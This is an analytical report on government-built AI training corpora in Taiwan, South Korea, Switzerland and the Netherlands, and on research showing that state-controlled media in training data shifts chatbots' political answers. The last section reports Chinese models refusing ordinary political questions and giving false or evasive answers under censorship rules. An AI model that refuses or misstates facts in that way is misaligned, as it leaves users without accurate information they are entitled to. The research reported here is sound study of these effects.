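Taiwan's government also runs an AI evaluation centre, which had tested 163 models by July 2026 on traditional Chinese, Taiwanese society and "Taiwan values", according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said that some American models give China's answers because they were trained on so much simplified Chinese, iamhlb reports. One of his examples contrasts Yushan, Taiwan's highest mountain, with Mount Everest.

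*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models about the island's sovereignty and found that the same model could give substantively different political answers in Chinese and in English. Differences between Chinese and English training text would produce this pattern, but so would post-training that makes models treat the question as more sensitive in Chinese.

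A test of national values has the same weakness as a national corpus, because somebody has to decide what the nation thinks. Some questions, such as the height of Yushan, have a factual answer, but Taiwanese voters are divided about relations with China. A model that always gave the officially preferred answer could get a perfect score and still misrepresent many of those voters.

### Taiwan's corpus

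Taiwan's government decided to collect text centrally after problems with its earlier efforts. In 2023 a Taiwanese research institute withdrew a model that had produced controversial answers. Taiwan's Control Yuan (2025), the state's watchdog, later found that the team behind TAIDE, a publicly funded model, had to gather text on its own and had only 58 datasets from the public sector.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened Taiwan's national corpus on 24 December 2025. MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* gives its initial size as 600 million tokens. MODA's project description, *Taiwan AI Training Corpus*, lists text on the arts, language, history, local culture, tourism and education.

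By December 2026 the corpus had 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets from over 200 agencies, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). The environment ministry had supplied about 3.5 billion of them, including research on water quality, climate and environmental protection. The announced figures for two other contributors show how uneven the mix is:

| Contributor | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
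|---|---|---|
| Environment ministry | 3.5 billion | 54% |
| Hakka Affairs Council, first contribution | 20 million | 0.3% |
| Academia Sinica, the national research academy | 6.2 million | 0.1% |
| Everyone else | about 3 billion | 46% |

#### How one ministry came to supply half the text

The corpus seems to contain so much text on water quality because of how MODA collected its material, not because anyone decided the subject was central to Taiwanese culture. It mostly asked agencies for text they already had, and some agencies had more than others. At a meeting in March 2026, MODA told local governments that text they had already published on the state's open-data site would be copied into the corpus automatically once approved, according to the minutes (數位發展部 [MODA], *建構「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」地方政府語料徵集研商會議紀錄*, 2026).

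MODA also ran a competition that ranked contributors purely by their number of tokens on 31 October, regardless of quality, variety or rarity. 數位發展部's *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026) sets out the rules, which included separate prizes for central agencies, local governments and private bodies. The ranking favoured ministries that commission long technical reports over those that publish poetry, and the environment ministry came first, ahead of the culture ministry.

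The timing fits this explanation. The corpus had just over 2 billion tokens at the end of August, according to 三立新聞網's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容* (2026). Even if the environment ministry had supplied all of them, about 1.5 billion of the ministry's 3.5 billion tokens must have arrived in the next three months, which include the last weeks of the competition. The ministry may have been planning to release its reports anyway.

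A developer can easily correct this bias, because Taiwan doesn't require anyone to use the corpus as it stands. If a developer kept a random tenth of the environment ministry's text, the corpus would shrink to 3.35 billion tokens, the ministry's share would fall from 54% to about 10%, and the Hakka council's share would rise to 0.6%. Repeating the council's text about nine times would bring its share to 5%, and the Apple experiments suggest that this much repetition is workable. A developer has to know the mix to make these changes, and one who trains on the whole corpus as downloaded will train a model disproportionately on text about river pollution.

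#### The state's account of Taiwan

Even without most of the environmental reports, the text is largely official. In July 2026, when the corpus had fewer than 1.5 billion tokens, Lin said it consisted mostly of regulations, research reports and publicity, according to iamhlb. The list of requested text that MODA gave local governments, *臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫十大文本資料類型*, explains why. It includes yearbooks, policy papers, press releases, speeches, festival brochures, environmental assessments and teaching materials. It also includes the reports that governments submit to local councils but doesn't mention the councillors' replies, although agencies may offer other kinds of text.

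Government text shows a country as its officials like to present it, but Taiwan's officials do not all belong to one party. The local governments that won prizes for their contributions were Taichung, Kaohsiung and Taipei. During 2026 the national opposition ran Taichung and Taipei, while the governing party ran Kaohsiung. Their press releases probably flatter different politicians, so some of their errors may cancel out. Errors are less likely to cancel out where all governments share an interest, such as in whether residents' complaints about public works were justified.

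#### Text from outside government

As of October 2026, only 111 of the corpus's 7,161 datasets (1.6%) had come from private contributors, according to 數位時代. Some of these contributions are closer to daily life than ministry documents are. A public television channel that broadcasts in Taiwanese, a Chinese language many people in Taiwan speak at home, gave transcripts of its programmes. An e-book company gave literary magazines, and a foundation gave specialist articles.

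MODA has asked publishers to contribute text without payment, and few have agreed. It promises that participation is voluntary and that contributors can withdraw their text. Po-Feng Lee, who chairs the nonprofit Open Culture Foundation, told 數位時代 that nobody would respond to an appeal to contribute text for free. When the foundation needed text for a small training project, it offered a one-off fee, a two-year limit on use and early access to the model.

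Taiwan's copyright law discourages private collectors from filling the gap. It has no clear exception for training, so copying text to train a model can be a criminal offence. In July 2025 a doctoral student released a free collection of traditional Chinese text that included 140,000 articles from the Central News Agency, and the agency filed a criminal complaint. The two sides settled, and the student took the whole collection down. Wu now rejects any text for Taiwan.md that might infringe copyright.

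In October 2026, MODA proposed that AI companies pay for the text they use, but it has not set rates or said who would receive the money (林, 2026, *數發部研議AI資料使用報酬，費率與分配方式待訂*). Until it does, the corpus will probably continue to represent people who write for the state better than it represents professional writers.

### South Korea's companies choose and the state checks

South Korea let companies choose the text. Its science ministry runs a competition to build Korean foundation models and provides public money for data. Five teams took part in the first round: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. On 27 August 2026 the ministry released the data that the teams had bought or made with this money. The release contained 29 datasets with about 1.56 trillion tokens, according to 최 (2026), *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*.

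The mix of data in the Korean release reflects what each company wanted to build. Upstage supplied about a trillion tokens for pretraining, or 64% of the total, an even larger share than the environment ministry has of Taiwan's corpus. Naver collected 2.34 million public videos and 520,000 broadcast videos, with text and spoken questions based on them. NC AI's data include technical documents from factories and recordings of people making complaints to public offices. LG gathered data on Korean homes for robots and similar machines.

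Two public bodies then checked the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, and removed anything whose licence did not allow release. The five teams had already used the data in the first round, so the checks affected only what other developers could get, not the models the teams had built. This is a much lighter form of approval than China's screening before training. A mistake by the Korean checkers also does less harm, because other developers can look for the missing text elsewhere.

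The ministry's announcement doesn't break down Upstage's trillion tokens by language or subject, so the release may contain less Korean writing than its size suggests. Korean text is still scarce, according to Kim Hyun-woo, who heads a laboratory that the chip company Nvidia is setting up with KAIST, a South Korean university. In EconoTimes' *Nvidia-KAIST Lab Sets 2027 Goal for Korean AI Training Data* (2026), Kim complains that much of what exists is translated or is awkward Korean written by AI. A translated text can increase a language's share of a corpus while describing life somewhere else. Kim's laboratory plans to generate and carefully check a million Korean samples, but Kim concedes that these won't close the gap.

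The collection involves judgments about national values even though its contents were chosen privately. SK Telecom wrote about 10,000 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, based on Korean law and what 최 describes as the universal values of Korean society, so the company had to decide which values Koreans share. But other developers can read the prompts and replace them.

### Public models in Switzerland and the Netherlands

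Apertus shows that a publicly funded model doesn't need a national corpus. Its Swiss developers, who include the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne, trained it mainly on web text. The training data had about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. No ministry approved the sources. The main limits were the developers' own rules on licences, personal data and toxic text, and their decision to honour site owners' opt-outs even in old crawls.

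This gives Apertus far more informal writing than Taiwan's corpus has. It also leaves Switzerland with a problem like Taiwan's, since most German on the web comes from Germany and most French from France. Honouring opt-outs may make this worse if Swiss newspapers block crawlers as often as reputable news sites elsewhere do.

The Dutch project GPT-NL, also publicly funded, chose to train its model from scratch on text it had permission to use. In 2025 Dutch news publishers agreed to supply their archives in return for a share of the model's revenue. Such a deal adds recent journalism, including reporting that embarrasses the government, which ministries are unlikely to provide when asked for their spare documents. The archives still lack text by people who have never written for a newspaper.

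National libraries could be another source of training text, because many receive a copy of nearly everything published in their country, whoever wrote it. For *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), CENL, the association of Europe's national librarians, asked its members how they create and govern text collections that AI developers might use.

### Does training on national data improve a model?

The fairest test would be to train the same model with and without the national text and compare the results. The Norwegian experiment on copyrighted books and newspapers came close to this, and adding the text improved most results on Norwegian tests. No such test of Taiwan's corpus has been made public. Twinkle AI has trained small models on it, and other users have built chatbots for finance and law, but these don't show how much the corpus contributed.

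The corpus is also small for its purpose. The TAIDE team used 22 billion tokens of traditional Chinese to adapt one of Google's Gemma models, more than three times what the national corpus now holds. AI Singapore, a government programme, used about 500 billion tokens for one of its models, according to iamhlb. Even in that data, 40% of the text was English, 10% was code and 9% was Chinese, and most of the rest was in Southeast Asian languages.

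AI Singapore's SEA-LION models allow a looser before-and-after comparison. Version 4.5 began as Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 27 billion weights. AI Singapore trained it to imitate a much larger Qwen model on questions and answers for Southeast Asia, then merged several versions. Its score on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages that AI Singapore also runs, rose from 67.25 to 72.69. Google's Gemma 4, which had no such training, scored 75.16.

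Regional training clearly helped on this test, but choosing a different starting model would have helped more. The same organisation built both the model and the test, so both probably reflect the same view of what matters in the region. The gain also came from instructions and a larger model's answers, so it is weak evidence about the value of books or official documents. Training on those answers may even have introduced a foreign viewpoint, since a model that imitates another can pick up its standard positions along with its skills.

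#### Facts and opinions may need different training

The value of a national corpus depends partly on what developers could achieve without one in post-training. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) argues that cultural knowledge has to come from pretraining. Its developers built Breeze 2 by training Meta's Llama 3 further on traditional Chinese news, forums, public documents and laws. They hold that later training on sample answers mainly teaches a model where to set boundaries and how to format its replies, and can't easily supply social knowledge that the base model lacks.

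Opinions seem easier to change late in a model's development. iamhlb describes a 2026 study on Singapore in which further training made a model 17.4 percentage points better, on average, at predicting the value preferences of groups it had not been trained on. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, adjusted the internal activity of a Chinese model that had memorised the line that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. This got the model to discuss Taiwan as it discusses other disputed territories, such as Crimea and Kashmir. Simply pushing it towards the opposite position did not work.

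If this division is right, a national corpus is most valuable for obscure local facts, such as court procedure or the names of villages, and a government that mainly wants different opinions from a model has quicker ways to get them. The evidence for the division is thin, though, because the Breeze developers are defending their own method and Tang's experiment covered only one model.

### Who is missing from the nation?

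A national corpus can correct foreigners' neglect of a country while repeating the country's neglect of its own minorities. The 2026 study on Singapore found a similar pattern. The model's predictions improved on average, but unevenly, and the gap widened for some groups, which a national average can hide.

Taiwan has made some effort with its regional languages. The education ministry contributed dictionaries of Taiwanese and of Hakka, the language of a large minority, to the corpus. In July 2026 the Hakka Affairs Council added the 20 million tokens in the table above, according to 中央社's *數發部偕客委會新增客語語料 充實本土AI訓練基礎* (2026). MODA says they include poetry, books on customs, language tests, speech transcripts and policy research. Some of this is presumably Mandarin writing about the Hakka, which can teach a model about Hakka customs but not the Hakka language.

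The council's text made up about 1.3% of the corpus when it was added. By December, growth elsewhere, mostly in environmental reports, had reduced that share to 0.3%, unless the council had added more text in the meantime. The Hakka share fell because the ministry's competition rewarded volume, not because any official removed material.

It is also not known how much the Hakka text helps. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable test, a quiz on Hakka culture that models answer with and without a search tool. Giving a model the quiz before and after training on the council's text would show what the model learned from it. Comparing those results with the results from the search tool would show whether the training was worth the effort.

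Taiwan's Indigenous peoples are harder to include. They make up 2.5% of the population, and few records of their oral traditions, rituals and crafts exist in digital form, according to *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*. MODA names the Council of Indigenous Peoples as a partner and asks local governments for Indigenous-language textbooks. Textbooks teach greetings and grammar, a small part of what a community says. To include more, someone would have to record and transcribe the stories, with the agreement of the people who tell them.

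Switzerland had a similar problem with Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak. The Apertus team gave the model extra Romansh examples in post-training. After that, it translated between German and Romansh better than Llama 3.3 did. The team could do this because Romansh speakers had already written textbooks, dictionaries and newspapers.

Migrants receive less attention. MODA's list includes Mandarin, Taiwanese, Hakka, Indigenous languages and local dialects, but not Vietnamese or Indonesian, although hundreds of thousands of people from Southeast Asia work in Taiwan. These workers probably appear in the corpus mainly as the subject of labour statistics and safety leaflets. A corpus that aims to preserve a national culture has no obvious place for people from other cultures, even if they will use the resulting chatbots to read a contract or find a doctor.

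An official corpus can include dissent unintentionally. An environmental assessment may record residents' objections to a factory, and the minutes of a public hearing may quote them. The environment ministry's very large share of the corpus could therefore contain more disagreement with the government than a collection of cultural brochures would, although research on water quality is unlikely to include much. The published description gives token counts by agency, not by author or opinion, so readers can't tell whether the ministry's share does.

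Builders of national corpora have tried several ways to get closer to ordinary speech. Taiwan asks for conversations between officials and callers, with personal details removed, and has television transcripts. South Korea has NC AI's recordings of complaints and Naver's videos. People who call a public office are usually making a request, and television dialogue is scripted, but both are closer to everyday language than a white paper is.

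Another Korean dataset is meant to represent the population through fictional Koreans. Nvidia generated seven million of them from government statistics, and EconoTimes reports that LG used them in developing a model. This method can match the real population's distribution of age, sex or region exactly, which no collection of found text does. But a language model generates the words attributed to a farmer or a widow, so the dataset inherits any prejudice in that model. It also omits people missing from the statistics, such as undocumented migrants.

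## Does state-controlled text change what models say about politics?

Tests of national corpora have mostly measured what a model knows about a country, so they don't show whether official text makes its answers more favorable to the government. Researchers have tested this more directly with Chinese text, because the Chinese state controls a great deal of writing and its control often leaves identifiable traces. They found that state-controlled text shifts a model's political answers, and that ordinary web corpora contain a lot of it even though no developer chose to include it.

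### Two Chinese encyclopedias

China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, and did so off and on before that. People there are more likely to use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. Its reviewers check every edit before publication, its editors must register under their real names, and entries on political leaders or the military may cite only government media. It has no entry on the "June 4th Incident", the Chinese Wikipedia's title for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as the Chinese Wikipedia, and developers were increasingly using it to train Chinese language software.

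Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, tested what difference that choice makes. They used word embeddings, an older technology than chatbots, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case). Words that tend to appear together get similar lists. Other researchers had already trained one set of embeddings on Baidu Baike and another on the Chinese Wikipedia, using the same method. For a word t, such as "democracy", Yang and Roberts calculated

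s(t) = average cos(t, positive words) − average cos(t, negative words),

where cos is 1 if two words' lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If "democracy" averages 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones, its score is 0.10.

They did this with two sets of words. One set contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, as Communist Party propaganda does when it compares China with Western democracies. The other contains general words of praise and blame from a dictionary. As a benchmark, they also scored embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The table gives each source's difference from the Chinese Wikipedia in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean the source is less favorable to a subject. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

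| Subject | Baidu Baike, stability or chaos | Baidu Baike, praise or blame | *People's Daily*, stability or chaos | *People's Daily*, praise or blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.97 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
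| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.29 |

On most subjects, a user-written encyclopedia differed from Wikipedia in the same direction as the Party's newspaper did. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

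Dissidents are the exception, scoring worse on one measure and better on another. Yang and Roberts think that Baidu Baike has too little text about them for the embeddings to form clear associations. Of 18 people the Party denounces, 12 had more pages linking to them on the Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, although the Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller. Censorship thus slanted the corpus's text on permitted subjects and left little text on some forbidden ones.

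#### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Yang and Roberts then used the embeddings in software that sorts news headlines into positive and negative. They trained every version on the same 2,600 or so hand-labelled headlines, changing only the embeddings, and tested the software on about 9,200 headlines that mentioned the political words. The software rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively with Baidu Baike's embeddings than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. There was no clear difference for headlines about surveillance and social control. The size of the slant depended on the type of classifier. For headlines about freedom, it was about three times as large with the simplest type as with the most accurate one.

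None of this showed up in overall accuracy. The best classifier got 82.8% of headlines right with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the censored encyclopedia. Wikipedia's associations caused mistakes too. One headline asked whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture" in the West. Human readers and the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative, but the Wikipedia version labelled it positive.

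The comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge, because the two encyclopedias also differ in who writes for them and what those people know. The Chinese Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, because it presumably has few editors on the mainland and censorship has affected it too. Research on an earlier block, in 2005, found that even editors outside China contributed less afterwards, apparently because they had lost many of their readers.

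Embeddings are much simpler than modern language models. But each set was trained on only one corpus, so comparing them is the closest thing to a test of training on approved text alone.

### How much state text is already in web corpora?

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team, led by Hannah Waight of the University of Oregon, that looked for the same influence in chatbots. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 and reports six connected studies.

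The first study searched for state text in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared the corpus with two collections of state text. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* gives the sizes of both. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that the team had traced to government scripts. *Speaking with One Voice*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, explains that these articles come from government-run news such as the Xinhua agency and that many papers must print them, usually on the orders of the Party's Publicity Department. Researchers identified them with the help of more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. The other collection has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Party study app.

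*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's companion site, describes the matching method. Software cut every document into overlapping runs of five words and compared them with those in the state articles. The similarity score ranges from 0 for no shared runs to 1 for identical text, and a document counted as a match at 0.2 or above. If a web page and a state article each have 500 distinct runs and share 100 of them, the score is 100/√(500 × 500) = 0.2.

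About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was higher among documents that name political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the term. It was highest among documents that mention the plenums of the Party's Central Committee.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, according to *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, a University of California San Diego news release by Clark and Kiderra. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer who tried to remove state text by blocking official sites would miss nearly nine tenths of it.

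Several accounts of the study stress that documents matching state text are 41 times as common in CulturaX as documents from the Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven, because it counts state text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site, and other sites copy Wikipedia too. Comparing sites with sites is fairer and happens to give the same ratio. Chinese government and court sites supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents with a known web address, about 41 times Wikipedia's share. But much of what those sites publish is presumably routine paperwork. Developers also often add Wikipedia separately and repeat it, so its weight in a finished training mix can be much higher than in the raw crawl.

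The 1.64% measures how far official wording has spread. A page could match without agreeing with the state, for example if a critic quotes a speech at length. The state's whole influence on Chinese web text could be considerably larger, because the count leaves out newspaper articles that editors toned down to avoid trouble and text that censors have removed.

#### Counting by website instead

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counting pages by website. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor, two popular corpora drawn from Common Crawl, for pages from outlets listed in State Media Monitor. This database grades state and public media by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million not counting repeats across crawls. The database includes public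 broadcasters such as the BBC, so the researchers separated state-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones.

State media supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages by this count, about an eighth of the 1.64% share in CulturaX. The two results are compatible, because if 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX are on official or news sites, those make up 12% of 1.64%, or about 0.2%. The corpora and the lists of sites differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it illustrates how much a count by website can miss.

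In smaller languages state media matter far more, even by website:

| Language | Pages from state or public media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
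| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

Roughly one in ten Uyghur pages comes from a state-controlled outlet. A developer who collects everything available in Uyghur will get a corpus that a few governments strongly influence, even though none of them approved it. Norwegian Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic depend on public money to a similar degree, but that money pays for editorially independent broadcasters.

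Among English pages from state and public media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent public broadcasters left the corpus, much as reputable newspapers did. Over the same period, state and public media together fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. These shares imply that controlled outlets rose only slightly, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change that began in 2024 to publishers that opted out of crawling.

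The labels also affect these figures. The researchers applied the database's 2025 grades to every year, and that edition had just reclassified the American agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 grades, the rise is from 33% to 82%. "Controlled" outlets also include Al Jazeera and Russia's state media, whose editorial lines differ. Li and colleagues found that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions on Crimea. A model trained on both at least learns that the matter is disputed. One department scripts all the official articles in Chinese newspapers, so they don't offer this contrast.

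#### Phrases that commercial models know by heart

Finding state text in an open corpus doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it, because they could have filtered it out. The second study by Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether models had memorised such text. They chose 2,000 distinctive 20-word phrases, half from state text and half from general web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether it continued with something close to the second half. A model that hadn't been trained on the phrase would almost never succeed.

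The commercial models completed 3–10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. Models memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so this is good evidence that the state phrases were common in the companies' data. It doesn't show whether the models learned them from a Party newspaper or from one of the many pages that repeat it.

The team has since repeated the test on newer models, which completed more of the phrases. *Memorization Evidence*, the page that reports this, also lists changes to the method. Only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, so part of the increase may come from the wording of the test.

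### Training a model on more of it

The third study is the only one of the six that changed the training text and observed the result. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, in three separate runs on Chinese text. One run used scripted news, one used other articles from state-controlled media, and one used random documents from CulturaX. They then asked each new version and the original about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared the answers in pairs.

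After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained version gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Blueprint for Free Speech gives an example from a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model called it "an autocratic country", while the retrained version said it is a democratic country and used the official term "people's democracy".

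The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favorable, not by how much. A model whose answers became slightly more favorable on every question would score 100%, while one that produced propaganda on half the questions and didn't change on the rest would score 75%, assuming judges split evenly on identical answers.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that the other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable. Other state media had a smaller effect than scripted news, and random web text had the smallest. Some effect from random text is unsurprising, because a sample of 6,400 documents from CulturaX would contain about 105 that match state text (1.64%), and many of the others were written by people who also had censors to consider. Llama 2 had also learned mostly from English, so ordinary Chinese text might move its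 answers in Chinese towards what people write in China. The effect of scripting is therefore the difference between the results for scripted and random text, which is smaller than the difference between the results for scripted text and the original model.

The training also changed answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese. This supports the Taiwanese digital minister's complaint that simplified Chinese text makes some models give China's answers. A Taiwanese developer who carefully collects traditional Chinese text would still have to account for the simplified Chinese text in the model's training data.

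#### What the experiment leaves open

In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published on the political science site Good Authority, the researchers urge caution about this result because recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. In a commercial model, state text is spread through the whole corpus and competes with all the other text. The experiment may exaggerate how much the state text in an ordinary web corpus matters.

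The error could go the other way for a corpus made up only of approved text. Llama 2 had already been trained on a great deal of text about China from sources that no Chinese official had approved, and adding 6,400 articles didn't erase what it had learned. A model trained from scratch on approved text would have no other sources to counter it. The team didn't train one, because large models take months and cost millions of dollars. They measured the effect of adding state text to a model already trained on mixed sources. Yang and Roberts's embeddings were trained only on censored text, but embeddings can't write an answer.

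### The same question in two languages

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model with and without state text, so the remaining studies looked for indirect evidence of its influence. State text about China is mostly in Chinese, so if it influences a model, the model's answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a given leader is a good one, and filled in names to produce 828 questions. They asked GPT-3.5 each question in both languages. Nine annotators then compared the answers without knowing each answer's original language. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government in 75.3% of pairs. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*,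 a summary in an AI newsletter. The researchers found no meaningful difference between that figure and chance, so GPT-3.5 was evidently not just more favourable to governments in general when answering in Chinese.

The questions researchers write may not resemble the ones people ask. The fifth study used 822 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese, along with English translations. Language models judged the answers, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in nearly 75% of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o.

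#### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. This threshold excludes languages such as Spanish and English, whose text comes from many media systems. The models answered about 135 questions per country in both English and the local language. Language models, in some cases the same ones, then judged which answer was more favorable to those in power. The researchers compared the results with each country's score in the World Press Freedom Index.

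Local-language answers favoured the government more in countries where the press was less free. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time in the countries with the worst press-freedom ratings and 54% in those with the best. The team has since repeated the test with models up to GPT-5.5 and found the same pattern.

Waight and colleagues stress that this result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, or text that models translate and judge less well. Using English as the yardstick adds another problem. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a model rates the governments of Norway and Turkmenistan at 6 in their own languages, but in English rates Norway's at 6 and Turkmenistan's at 3. The local answer is then more favourable than the English one for Turkmenistan but not for Norway, even though the two local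 ratings are the same. The test shows that answers in the two languages differ more for countries with controlled media, but it can't show by itself which language's answers depart from a fair account.

The studies make a stronger case together than any of them does alone. State-controlled text is in the corpora, commercial models have memorised phrases from it, adding more of it shifts answers, and the shift appears where the text is concentrated. The researchers don't claim that AI companies wanted this result or that governments wrote their news with chatbots in mind, but they think governments now have a reason to do so. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, points out that chatbot users can get the same message as readers of a state newspaper without seeing who published it.

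### Refusals and slant in Chinese models

A Chinese chatbot's answers can reflect two further influences. Its developer has probably screened the corpus under the official standards, and has then taught the model what to avoid. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Each model answered every question in 100 separate conversations.

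When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when refusals were excluded. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

Refusals are a sign of post-training, or of a separate filter on the finished service. A base model whose training data never mentions a massacre will complete a sentence about it with a guess instead of refusing. Pan and Xu's other comparisons fit this explanation. The models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that gaps in Chinese text aren't the main cause. The Chinese models also refused much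 less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which people in China may discuss within limits, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain their behaviour either.

The language comparison is weaker evidence about the models' training data, because China's standards require developers to screen text in every language they use, which would leave the same gaps in English and Chinese. Pan and Xu don't rule out a role for the data, and they caution that their study is observational. ChatGLM, the model that refused least, was released before the 2023 regulation took effect. That timing is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which could explain the difference instead.

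#### What does the model still know?

False answers are harder to trace to a cause than refusals. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% of the American models'. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at around 8%. Some of the false answers denied the premise, such as one that said no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the key fact, for instance by describing how China manages the internet without mentioning that it blocks sites. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

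The chatbot may have invented the scientist because its training corpus contained almost nothing about Liu, or because post-training taught it to avoid him. Pan and Xu tested finished chatbots, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Where the developer has released a base model, a researcher could give it the start of a sentence about the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize and measure the probability it assigns to Liu's name. If the probability is high, the corpus contained the fact and later training hid it.

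Retraining is a second test, because O'Brien and colleagues found that it undoes safety training much faster than it restores knowledge filtered out of the corpus. If a Chinese model starts to describe the Tiananmen crackdown correctly after brief retraining on unrelated questions, that knowledge must already have been in the model. Audrey Tang's experiment on a Chinese model's answers about Taiwan suggests that at least some of the relevant knowledge remains in the model. This is probably true in general, because a corpus that passes China's standards can still contain a good deal of forbidden text.

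Chinese regulators have pressed companies to control both the data they use and their models' output. In a 2025 campaign, according to the official report quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. A model released since then may have gaps in its knowledge and also be restricted from sharing what it does know.

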